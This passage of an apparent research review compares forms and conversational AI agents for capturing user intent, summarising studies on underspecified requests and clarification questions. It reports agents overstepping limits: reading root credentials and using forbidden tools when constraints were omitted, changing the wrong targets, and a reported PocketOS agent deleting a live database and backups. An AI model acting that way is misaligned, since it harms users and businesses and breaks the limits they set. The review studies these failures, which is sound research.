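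The smaller study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), had 20 people, mostly computer science students, do two tasks with each interface. Accuracy differed clearly on only one of the four tasks. People using the chatbot were better at identifying the machine that wasted the most energy while idle. They were also faster on that task and on one of the two simple look-up tasks. Only ten people did each task with each interface, so the results on the other three tasks are not evidence that the interfaces were equally accurate.

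After the tasks, 12 participants rated the chatbot more useful and 2 rated the dashboard more useful. But when the researchers asked which they would choose if they needed to be confident, 18 chose the dashboard, 2 said both, and nobody chose the chatbot alone. Some said they wanted to see the underlying figures. Others had asked the chatbot the same question again to see whether the answer changed.

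The larger study, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), assigned 134 managers from industry to one interface or the other and gave them three tasks of increasing difficulty. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 against criteria they had fixed in advance.

| Task | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Middle | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Hardest | 0.47 | 0.50 |
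| Average | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The difference in the averages was not significant, but the gap between the interfaces changed significantly with task difficulty. The chatbot had a clear advantage on the easiest task, while the dashboard was slightly but not significantly ahead on the hardest. Managers using the chatbot also reported less mental effort, but this advantage shrank as the tasks became harder. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice and fatigue may explain some of the pattern.

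Figliè and colleagues suggest that harder questions require people to compare several figures at once, which is easier when the figures stay on the screen. In a chat, people have to scroll back to earlier figures or remember them. Someone who gives a long instruction in pieces could have similar difficulty keeping track of what the agent has understood so far, but the study did not test this.

Managers who rated their own data skills as low scored 0.12 higher with the chatbot than with the dashboard. This counts slightly against Nielsen's argument that chatbots put people with weak literacy at a disadvantage, although reading charts and writing requests are different skills, and the researchers' main test did not show that data skills mattered. Dizon and colleagues also cite a 2016 randomised trial by Bickmore and colleagues, in which people with low literacy used conversational software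 to find health information they had failed to find with an ordinary search engine.

Both factory studies measured answer quality. Participants had to find answers that the researchers had chosen. They did not tell the software to do anything, so they could score perfectly without the system recording anything they wanted.

### Speaking a record instead of typing it

Wolny and Szczerbak (2025) developed a digital assistant for a hotel lobby, and hotel staff needed to keep its information up to date. *Voice CMS* compared two ways of doing this. Seven people each did nine tasks twice, once by speaking to the assistant and once by filling in a form on a screen. In an easy task, they reported that the jacuzzi was out of order that day. In a hard one, they changed prices on the restaurant menu, removed a dish and added another with its ingredients. The voice system asked about unclear or missing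 details and read back a summary for approval.

The researchers graded each finished record by hand from 1 to 5, where 4 or more meant the assistant could safely use it with guests. Records averaged 4.54 with the form and 4.40 with the voice system. With only seven people, a gap this small could easily be due to chance. The form was also quicker, at 179 seconds per task compared with 204 for the voice system, and participants rated it easier to use.

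In Wolny and Szczerbak's study, nobody preferred the form to speaking for easy updates, but preference shifted towards the form as the updates became more complex. They had expected people to prefer speaking for complicated updates, because they would not have to fit the information into fields. One participant explained that an error such as "8.20 instead of 8-20" was harder to catch in a spoken summary. On a hotel notice, that error could turn opening hours of eight in the morning to eight in the evening into a single time. Typed conversation would avoid this particular problem, since the user could see the characters.

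Of the side-by-side studies here, this one comes closest to measuring fidelity, because the graders could compare each record with the information the participant had been told to enter. But a single grade combines wrong, missing and badly worded details, so it does not show how many records contained, say, a wrong price. The participants also worked from written instructions, and one of them suspected that the result might have been different if the information had not been so concise. Hotel staff would more likely have to work out for themselves what guests needed to know.

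### Chatbots against web surveys

Surveys offer larger samples, though the best-known comparison is now dated. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020) asked about 600 video game players for their opinions of two game trailers. Half filled in an ordinary web survey, and half talked to a chatbot that asked open-ended questions and followed up on their answers. The researchers rated more than 5,200 free-text responses on how informative, relevant, specific and clear they were, criteria based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. People who talked to the chatbot gave significantly better answers by these criteria. Four of the seven researchers worked for Juji, a chatbot company.

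This result is often relevant to people choosing between a chatbot and a form, but the web survey also consisted mostly of open-ended questions, so both groups wrote in their own words. A main difference was that the chatbot could ask follow-up questions. The study gives some support to asking them, but it doesn't show whether free text is better than a fixed list of choices.

A detailed answer may also misrepresent what the person thinks. Xiao and colleagues mention evidence that people give more positive opinions when talking to an agent. A player who said something specific and kind about a trailer they disliked would have received a good score. The study measured answer quality but had no independent record of the players' opinions to check the answers against.

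Other older studies had mixed results. Figliè and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Speier and Morris in which people, much like the managers, were more accurate with text-based queries on simple tasks and with a visual interface on complex ones. Wolny and Szczerbak cite 2003 work by Damianos and colleagues, which suggested that people may prefer a voice interface and work faster with it but make more errors. These systems understood far less language than current ones, so their error rates are of little use today, but the studies do show that the fastest or preferred interface isn't always the most accurate.

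### What each comparison measured

| Study | People | What it measured | What it compared the result with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dizon and colleagues | 73 | Speed and effort | Whether the software received the correct operation |
| Figliè and colleagues, students | 20 | Speed and answer quality | Answers fixed by the researchers |
| Figliè and colleagues, managers | 134 | Speed and answer quality | Answers fixed by the researchers |
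| Wolny and Szczerbak | 7 | Speed and record quality, which partly reflects fidelity | Information assigned to the participant |
| Xiao and colleagues | About 600 | Engagement and answer quality | Standards for a good answer |

None of the five studies compared the result with what the participant independently wanted, and only the hotel study checked a record against an assigned intention. The prescribing research is better on this point because Cochran and colleagues compared doctors' own notes with their orders, but it doesn't include conversations.

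Forms misrecord a small but persistent share of what people want, and they do worse when the list has no suitable option. Nobody has produced a comparable figure for requests to a current agent from the same sort of people with the same needs, so we can't directly say whether a form or a conversation is more accurate.

### An experiment that would answer the question

An adequate experiment would first establish what each person wants. A written task is convenient to assign, but participants can copy its wording into a chat instead of putting a wish into their own words. It also lists every detail, so they have little to forget. Researchers could instead convey the task through pictures, a calendar and a budget, or recruit people who are about to make a real purchase.

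The researchers would also need to find out about limits that people don't mention, perhaps by showing participants a range of possible tickets and asking which they would accept. Asking beforehand may remind people that some tickets are non-refundable, but if the researchers wait until afterwards, people may talk themselves into liking what they got. Asking half the participants before and the other half after would show how much the timing matters.

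The researchers would then randomly assign participants to make the purchase with either a good form or a good conversational system. A third group could use an interface that combines chat with controls. For every purchase, the researchers would record the user's exact words or clicks, any questions and answers, and every value in the final action, noting whether the user chose it, it was a default, or the agent assumed it. Dizon's team logged the operations and the number of messages, so a similar study would need only a fuller log.

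Keeping the original words helps separate imprecise users from incompetent software, which was hard to do in the 1983 database experiment. Independent readers could list the actions that fit each request. If a request fits only one ticket and the agent buys another, the software has failed. If it fits 80 tickets, the user was imprecise, even if the agent happens to buy the right one.

Researchers should count wrong values, missing details and extra actions separately. They should also keep a separate count of cases where the interface had no way to express what the user wanted, since these don't appear in a form's records. For each error, they should note whether the user spotted it before the purchase went through, because correcting "this Friday" to "next Friday" takes a few seconds at that stage, while a user who discovers the mistake at the station has lost the fare.

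Such a study would have to be fairly large. Suppose a form gets 2% of purchases wrong, within the range that Cochran and colleagues found between notes and prescriptions, and a conversation gets 4% wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,140 purchases with each interface, and more if each person made several. The hotel study had 63 records per interface, so at a 2% error rate its form would have produced one or two wrong records.

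## What do people leave out of free-text requests, and what does it cost?

Until someone runs that experiment, some of the best evidence of what people leave out is what they add when a first answer disappoints them. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected such additions from three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science. For two weeks, the three asked a research agent questions from their own work. The agent searches the literature and writes a long answer with citations. When an answer fell short, they rewrote the question until they got one that satisfied them. Each new version had to stand alone because the agent could not take follow-up messages.

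This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 pairs, the final question contained information that the first had lacked.

| Missing from the first question | Share of the 176 pairs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 45% | Time period, place, population |
| Technical terms | 37% | The exact name of a concept or substance |
| Preferences | 33% | Criteria, comparisons, format of the answer |

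About a fifth of the 176 first questions lacked more than one of these.

The 87% figure can't be applied to people's questions in general, because the three researchers shared only conversations in which the first answer had failed. Questions that worked first time are missing, as are omissions that nobody noticed. Three people are also too few to represent users in general. Some of the additions may not have been omissions. A researcher who reads a long answer may learn a new term from it, or realise only then that they care about one country, which is the third situation that Ram and colleagues describe.

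A search form with fields for period, place and population would probably have prompted the researchers to specify much of the missing scope. It would have helped less with technical terms, because someone who doesn't know a term can't type it into a field either, though they might recognise it in a list.

### The same questions with details removed

To measure the effect of such gaps, Wen and colleagues took questions from three existing test sets and had a language model weaken them. The model removed the scope, replaced technical terms with generic words, removed the preferences, or did all three. The rewrites seem realistic. When the team weakened the researchers' final questions in the same way, another model tried to tell the results from the first questions people had really typed. It was right only 58% and 54% of the time in two attempts.

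Three research agents answered the complete and the weakened questions. A language model graded each answer by how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question. On one test set, DR Tulu, the agent the three researchers had used, scored 0.79 out of 1 with complete questions, 0.62 without scope, 0.57 with generic terms and 0.29 with everything removed. Removing preferences alone usually did less harm. Across all agents and test sets, removing everything lowered the average score by 26% to 65%.

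However, citation quality barely changed. With everything removed, the share of cited documents that supported the answer's claims went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model using the same search tools. Neither change was statistically significant. So checking the references would not reveal that the answer addressed the wrong question.

One question was about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question named a species of fungus that traps worms. With only "a fungus" in place of the name, the answer covered other species and even structures inside mushrooms. But some omissions were harmless. DR Tulu got full marks on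 a question about treating eczema with methotrexate, with or without the detail that the eczema was moderate to severe.

The answer about lung bleeding might have been a good reply to the question DR Tulu received. The low score measures how far the answer was from what the user wanted, which is the relevant harm here, but it doesn't show that the agent reasoned badly. Removing every detail is also more extreme than what the three researchers usually did.

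Wen and colleagues also checked how the agents dealt with the gaps. With everything removed, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing in 73% to 93% of runs on two of the test sets, and in 48% to 80% on the third. GPT-5.4 asked the user a question in 13% to 18% of runs, while the other two agents asked in at most 2%. In the remaining runs, the agent stated an assumption and carried on.

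In three of the four kinds of weakened question, scores fell further when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because agents noticed the ambiguity mainly when it was severe. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of a stated assumption to the user. Someone who reads in the first line that an answer assumes bleeding in the lungs can stop there and rewrite the question.

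### AM-Bench: one task in seven versions

A report on the wrong subject wastes an hour of reading, but an agent with access to files and accounts can do more damage. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, setting permissions on a folder and summarising access logs.

Each task began as a full request that stated the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (which files and sources to use and how to submit the result) and the constraints (what the agent may open or change). Each of six weaker versions left one of these three either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the full request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with a missing goal names the file without asking for anything.

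Five language models attempted every version in each of four harnesses, the software that passes a model its instructions and carries out its tool calls. Each of the 20 model-harness combinations had three attempts at each version, for a total of 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs.

Huang and colleagues scored every run on completion and compliance. A run was complete if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. It was compliant if the agent broke none of the constraints in the full version, and they checked this from a log of the agent's actions. A run counted as a success only if it passed both tests.

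| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

For all three kinds of information, leaving it out did more harm than making it ambiguous, but the kinds of failure differed. Without a clear goal, agents mostly left the work unfinished. Unclear context also made them search more. With ambiguous context, they processed about 69% more text than with the full version, and providers usually charge by the amount of text.

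When requests left out the constraints, agents finished slightly more tasks than with the full requests, but broke a rule in every task they finished. A user who looked only at the finished work would see nothing wrong. In a task that involved creating a storage bucket (a place to keep files online), one agent completed all three runs with the full request and all three without the constraints. Without the constraints, though, it also read the account profile and the root credentials.

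### Rules that nobody had told the agents

Because of the test's design, the bottom row doesn't show that agents disregard sensible limits unless someone spells them out.

Huang and colleagues held the agents to the full version's rules in all seven versions, even when the request left some of those rules out. In the scheduling task, the full request prohibits the agent from opening protected profiles and validation packets. The version without constraints drops the prohibition and adds, "Before finalization, use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." The tool descriptions also differ. In the full version, the description of the tool for getting the validation packet includes a warning that it "exposes protected credentials and is not needed." In the version without constraints, the description offers "the complete validation packet for this task."

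A new employee with those instructions would probably open the packet too. The instructions for building the other tasks allowed similar invitations, so the 0% partly measures how agents respond when a task invites them to do something the scoring forbids.

The 12.5% success rate with missing goals has a different problem, which is that nobody answered the agents' questions. An agent that sensibly asked what to do and then waited was counted as failing. Agents asked a question in 31.8% of these runs, so this doesn't explain all the failures. For one combination of model and harness, 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal obeyed the rules but left the task unfinished, and the agent had asked for information in only 55 of them.

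Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness in the full version. When goals were missing, the success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. When constraints were missing, it rose to just 3.2%, because agents had asked a question in only 4.9% of those runs. These estimates are generous because the researchers assumed that an answer would supply everything missing and ignored any rules the agent had broken before asking.

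Wen and colleagues think developers need to train agents explicitly to identify missing information. Missing limits on what the agent may do may be especially hard to identify. A message that names a file but doesn't say what to do with it is obviously incomplete, while a request to schedule a meeting seems complete even if it doesn't list the files the agent should leave alone.

### Limits that a form sets by leaving things out

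The forbidden tools were available in all seven versions of the scheduling task, so only the wording of the request and the tool descriptions discouraged agents from using them. Clear wording worked very well. In the combination that Huang and colleagues examined closely, the agent used a forbidden tool in 0.7% of runs with the full version and 99.3% of runs without constraints.

A structured interface sets many such limits without stating them. A train booking form has no button that opens the company's payroll records, so a traveller doesn't need to think of forbidding it. An agent with access to the traveller's whole computer might be able to open those records, so someone has to think of the limit in advance.

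People can't set limits well if they don't know what the agent can access. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of reported failures, includes a case in which Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location, then named the nearest McDonald's. It also notes that as agents become more autonomous, users have fewer chances to correct them along the way and depend more on limits set at the start.

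But the protection comes from the missing tool rather than the form. A developer could remove the payroll tool from an agent and still let people type their requests. Huang and colleagues didn't test this. Removing the tool probably would have had little downside, since agents completed 77% of the full versions while almost never breaking the access rules.

Forms also enforce only the limits their designers thought of. If a traveller's employer must pay for the trip but the form offers a saved personal card, the traveller can still choose the wrong card.

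AM-Bench also can't show how often ordinary users forget to state a limit, or how serious the forgotten limits are, because a language model drafted the weaker requests and the researchers reviewed them.

### Limits that an agent could have worked out

Two other tests come closer to measuring whether agents respect limits that a reasonable user would expect them to work out. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) has 205 requests for a simulated phone, each with unstated requirements that the agent could discover by exploring the phone. For example, "Delete old documents to free up space" implicitly excludes active projects and files with no backup. In another request, a user wants to share a colleague's earphones so they can each listen to a podcast with one ear. The agent should switch the sound to mono and centre the balance, or each person will hear only part of it.

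The best of 16 models met all the requirements in 48.3% of cases. This is better evidence of agents' judgement than the bottom row of AM-Bench, because the agents could have found the clues. It is not an error rate for everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only cases that at least one leading model had failed. They also didn't let the agents ask questions, and the models they tested, such as GPT-5.2-pro, are no longer the strongest available.

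In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of requests and kept the tools and their descriptions the same. They started with 69 tasks from the work of running software systems, such as deleting an old version of some code or silencing an alert. From these they made 2,208 requests, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect other people. Some requests named the exact item to delete, while others said something like "the old one" when several items fit that description.

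Depending on the agent, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted went beyond what the user intended, by changing the wrong thing, doing too much, or both. Agents changed the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear. They were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would be serious, which is worrying if we want agents to save their questions for risky cases, as Terry and colleagues recommend. The overall rates are high partly because most of the requests were deliberately vague and the researchers had turned off the usual approval prompts.

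Ji and colleagues also describe a reported 2026 accident at the company PocketOS. An agent was working on a task in the company's test environment, but its instructions didn't restrict it to that environment. It deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the car rental businesses that relied on them.

On a form, the user would choose the item to delete from a list, so they couldn't answer "the old one", though they could still click the wrong line.

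### The leaders did not stay ahead

Buyers and developers often compare models by their scores on complete, carefully written tasks. In AM-Bench, those scores were a poor guide to performance on incomplete tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest average success rates on the full versions, about 84% and 82%. Averaged over the six weaker versions, their rates were 17.0% and 13.6%, the two lowest of the five models. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest success rate on the full versions but the highest when the goal was missing.

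Unanswered questions do not seem to explain why the leaders fell behind. Luna asked the fewest questions of the five models, and their order stayed the same when Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers.

The harness also mattered. GLM-5.3 averaged 30.6% on the weaker versions in a harness called NanoBot, the best of all 20 combinations, but Luna scored only 4.9% in the same harness. A company could therefore change how well its product handles vague requests by replacing the harness, which its users never see.

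Results also varied more between attempts. With the full version, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts in 85.0% of cases, and in all three in 67.0%. With the goal missing, the figures were 23.8% and 3.4%, so agents that succeeded at least once usually failed on another attempt at the same request. Participants in the 1983 database study had complained of similar unpredictability when they reworded their English queries, whereas these agents received the same wording each time.

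### Programmers add details as they go

In these tests, a single message had to contain everything. Real users can send another message, and records of people programming with agents show that they often do.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. A language model sorted the sessions by how the user behaved. One type of user, the "vague requester", leaves tasks underspecified and lets the agent decide. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to a stable goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, but the model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success.

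In *Programming by Chat*, a 2026 analysis of 11,579 sessions, about a third of messages had 50 characters or fewer. "Get me a ticket to Leeds on Friday morning" is 42 characters long. But a short message can still be precise. "Yes, the second one" can be clear after a list of two options.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions, including an earlier release of Baumann's data, and found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misread what the programmer wanted in 26.95% of these episodes, and a gap in the request was behind 44.10% of those misreadings. One agent, for example, took a request to divide results into pages as a request for endless scrolling.

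Overall, though, Tang and colleagues traced only 15.36% of the episodes to an unclear or incomplete instruction. They attributed 36.49% to agents failing to follow an instruction they had clearly received. The most common complaint, in 38.33% of episodes, was that the agent broke a limit the programmer had explicitly stated. So a user who states every limit may still not get what they asked for.

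These shares are rough estimates. A language model assigned the causes, and it agreed with human experts on 72% of a sample. In about a quarter of episodes, the cause was unclear from the log. The figures also omit any problems the programmers didn't notice or fixed without comment. People are more likely to notice when an agent breaks a rule they have just typed than when it makes a choice they never thought about, so the share due to incomplete instructions may well be too low.

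In 90.50% of episodes, the programmers lost only effort and some trust in the agent. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work that the programmer had not yet saved to the project's history. These results are encouraging for using conversation to build up a precise request, but they depend on programmers being able to inspect and undo each result.

### What developers leave out

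Companies that build agents can also give them incomplete instructions. The company behind a travel assistant usually writes a long prompt telling the model how to behave with every customer, and anything the prompt omits is missing from every conversation. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied such omissions in *What Prompts Don't Say*, using 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for travel advice, explanations of computer code and product descriptions. One requirement for the travel assistant was to warn about the weather. Each of their main test prompts stated only ten of the 20 requirements for a task.

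In 41.1% of cases, models met a requirement at least 98% of the time even though the prompt didn't state it. This share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as mentioning visas when a trip crosses a border. On average, models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt left it out.

Developers weren't very good at judging what they needed to say. Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from developers' existing prompts, and found that models met 65.2% of these without being told to.

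An updated model can also stop meeting requirements that users never stated. Large drops in performance after updates were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim.

Stating every requirement only partly solves the problem. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt stated only one. When a prompt stated 19 at once, GPT-4o met 85.0% and a smaller model, Llama 3.3, met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also did worse on others that had no obvious conflict. Newer models can probably manage longer lists. With the older ones, Yang and colleagues got better results by searching for the subset of requirements worth stating, which also shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

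They consider omissions less serious for ordinary users, who usually write a prompt once and need only one satisfactory response from the conversation. That is reasonable when the user can reject a draft itinerary, but less reassuring when the agent has already paid for the trip.

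## Do agents ask about missing information or assume it?

An agent told "Get me a ticket to Leeds on Friday morning" can buy a ticket, ask a question or do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed that software choose the action with the highest expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

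Horvitz's LookOut program read each email as the user opened it and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting when it was intermediate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose the user definitely wants a ticket, and the agent has a best guess about which one. Buying the right ticket is worth 1, buying the wrong one costs 9, and a question that always settles the matter costs 0.1 in time and patience. If the guess is right with probability p:

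- acting is worth p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9
- asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Acting is better than asking only when 10p − 9 > 0.9, so the agent's confidence p must be above 99%. If the penalty for a wrong ticket is only 1, acting is worth 2p − 1 and the threshold is 95%. In general, if the penalty is L for a mistake and c for a question, the agent should act without asking when p > 1 − c/(1 + L).

The thresholds are high because answering a question is so little trouble for the user. A traveller who picks standard class on 95% of trips is exactly at the lower threshold. But an agent that has filled in five details, each with a 90% chance of being right, has only a 59% chance of getting the whole ticket right, so it should ask in either case. If the user is driving and the penalty for asking is 0.5, the thresholds fall to 95% and 75%.

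LookOut also had to allow for users who didn't want an appointment at all. If doing nothing is worth 0, an unwanted appointment −9 and a needless question −0.1, LookOut should do nothing when the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 10%, ask when it is between 10% and about 98.9%, and act when it is higher. An agent that has just received a request can mostly ignore the lower threshold.

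Horvitz let these values change with circumstances, since unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly warns that a single fixed threshold may not give the best choice when other features of the actions vary. An agent that required 95% confidence for everything would be too cautious about drafting an itinerary and not cautious enough about buying a non-refundable ticket. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) adds that Horvitz's approach leaves out the harm caused by waiting for an answer. If the fare is rising while the agent waits, the user loses money as well as the few seconds it takes to read the question.

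If LookOut couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week of the calendar instead of guessing. The appointments it filled in were drafts that the user could edit before saving, so a wrong guess was easy to correct. A booking agent could likewise show the five trains on Friday morning and let the traveller choose, which is close to giving them a form.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

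An agent can follow Horvitz's rule only if it can tell how unsure it is and acts accordingly. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested these two things separately in ten language models, using 1,000 factual questions. People had labelled 575 of them as ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. The models first judged whether each question was ambiguous. In a separate test, they simply replied to each question, and another model checked whether the reply contained a clarification question.

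| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions that led it to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

The other four models recognised 60% to 68% of the ambiguous questions and asked about fewer than 1% of them. Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia made most of them even less likely to ask. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%.

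Su and Cardie conclude that models recognize ambiguity more often than they ask about it. They suggest that training rewards direct answers because human raters find them helpful. But the third column weakens the claim that models recognize ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B called almost as many clear questions ambiguous as ambiguous ones, so it could barely tell them apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, with gaps of about 24 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones.

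The researchers had also told the models to answer the questions, which discourages asking. A wrong guess about an actress does little harm, since the user can read the answer and ask again. The models are well behind current ones. The experiment is good evidence that a model can flag a problem in one setting and ignore it in another, but its rates shouldn't be applied to agents that book tickets.

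### Coding agents that guess the target

UnderSpecBench, Ji and colleagues' test of coding agents, is closer to that situation because a wrong guess changes the system the agent is working on. The requests had four levels of clarity about the action and four about the target. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the right thing and nothing else.

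The table covers all runs, including those where the agents did nothing, so it shows a lower share of runs where they went too far than it would if it counted only the runs where they acted.

| Agent and model | Right action only | Wrong target or too much | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
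| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |

DeepSeek-v4 took more correct actions and more harmful actions than any other model tested, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. It would have ranked first on a test that counted only completed tasks.

Agents' accuracy fell by far the most when requests were vague about the target. When the request named the exact item, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within scope. When the reference to the item was vaguest, only 8.6% were correct and within scope, and 75.1% changed the wrong thing. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, reducing the share of correct actions from 50.9% to 29.4%.

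The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64.0% when it could spread to shared systems. Horvitz's rule calls for a much larger difference. Only about 43% of their actions were right in either case, so asking a question with a penalty of 0.1 would be better on average than acting, even if mistakes carried no penalty.

Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three old branches to delete. Danger alone doesn't give it a particular question, and a very vague action may not either. Claude Code asked in 63.1% of runs at the third level of vagueness about the action but only 49.6% at the fourth. Similarly, agents in AM-Bench asked far more often about missing goals than about missing limits.

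The software around the model also affected how often it asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked roughly three times as often in Codex, its maker's coding agent, as in OpenCode. In OpenCode, it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user questions.

### What the newest models do

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested more recent models in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (November 2026). In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match the name. The agent has to look at the records to discover that the request is ambiguous. The researchers varied what the agent's search returned. The figures for earlier agents are averages over 36 models, and the figures for the newest agents cover two GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5.

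| What the search shows | Earlier agents that cancelled | Newest models that cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

When a count indicated two reservations, the newest models always looked up the second one and then held off cancelling. This is a large improvement over the results in UnderSpecBench and over most of the earlier agents. But when nothing indicated a second reservation, they cancelled the one they saw, which is hardly a failure of judgement because the search tool's description suggested that it returned every match.

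When the search result included a vague warning that other reservations might match, the newest models cancelled in fewer than 15% of runs, even when there was only one reservation. If the warning had given the number of matches, the models could have cancelled when there was one and asked when there were two.

Zhao and colleagues also modified a simulated online shop by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then changed the lookup to require a street address whenever two customers matched, much like a required field on a form, and to return an account only if the address was right. For users who knew their address, this prevented every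 wrong-account change, and agents completed as many tasks as when only one customer matched.

### The case for assuming

People working together often go ahead without asking. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from a building game in Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure and gave instructions to the other, the builder, who placed the blocks. Experts had marked 16 ambiguous references to things in the game, such as "the red end" when the row had two ends. The builders didn't ask about any of them at the time.

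The builders placed the blocks first and then asked something like "like that?" In one case, the architect mentioned "the previous one" and the builder chose the wrong block, then fixed it after the architect wrote "not the one you just placed". Asking first would have taken about as many messages. In another case, a builder misunderstood "the same thing on the other side" and had to rebuild a lot.

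The human builders asked about missing information. When an architect requested two more blocks without giving a colour, the builder asked, "what color blocks?" The language models in the study asked more than people did about ambiguous references and less about gaps in the task. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, asked relevant questions about five of the ambiguous references. However, these counts are tiny, and the models had been instructed to ask if anything was unclear, while the human builders had not.

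Madge and colleagues think the builders may have had little to gain by asking. In Horvitz's terms, a misplaced block does almost no harm, because the architect sees it at once and the builder can move it. An agent editing a draft is in a similar position as long as the user looks at the result, but an agent buying a ticket usually isn't.

### Questions that don't help

Asking also has drawbacks when the user can't answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed some of the information from reports of real software bugs, then let a model ask questions before a coding agent tried to fix each bug. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full report. Success rose with the first few questions and then levelled off, while the share of questions the user could answer fell.

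| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI, a small model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

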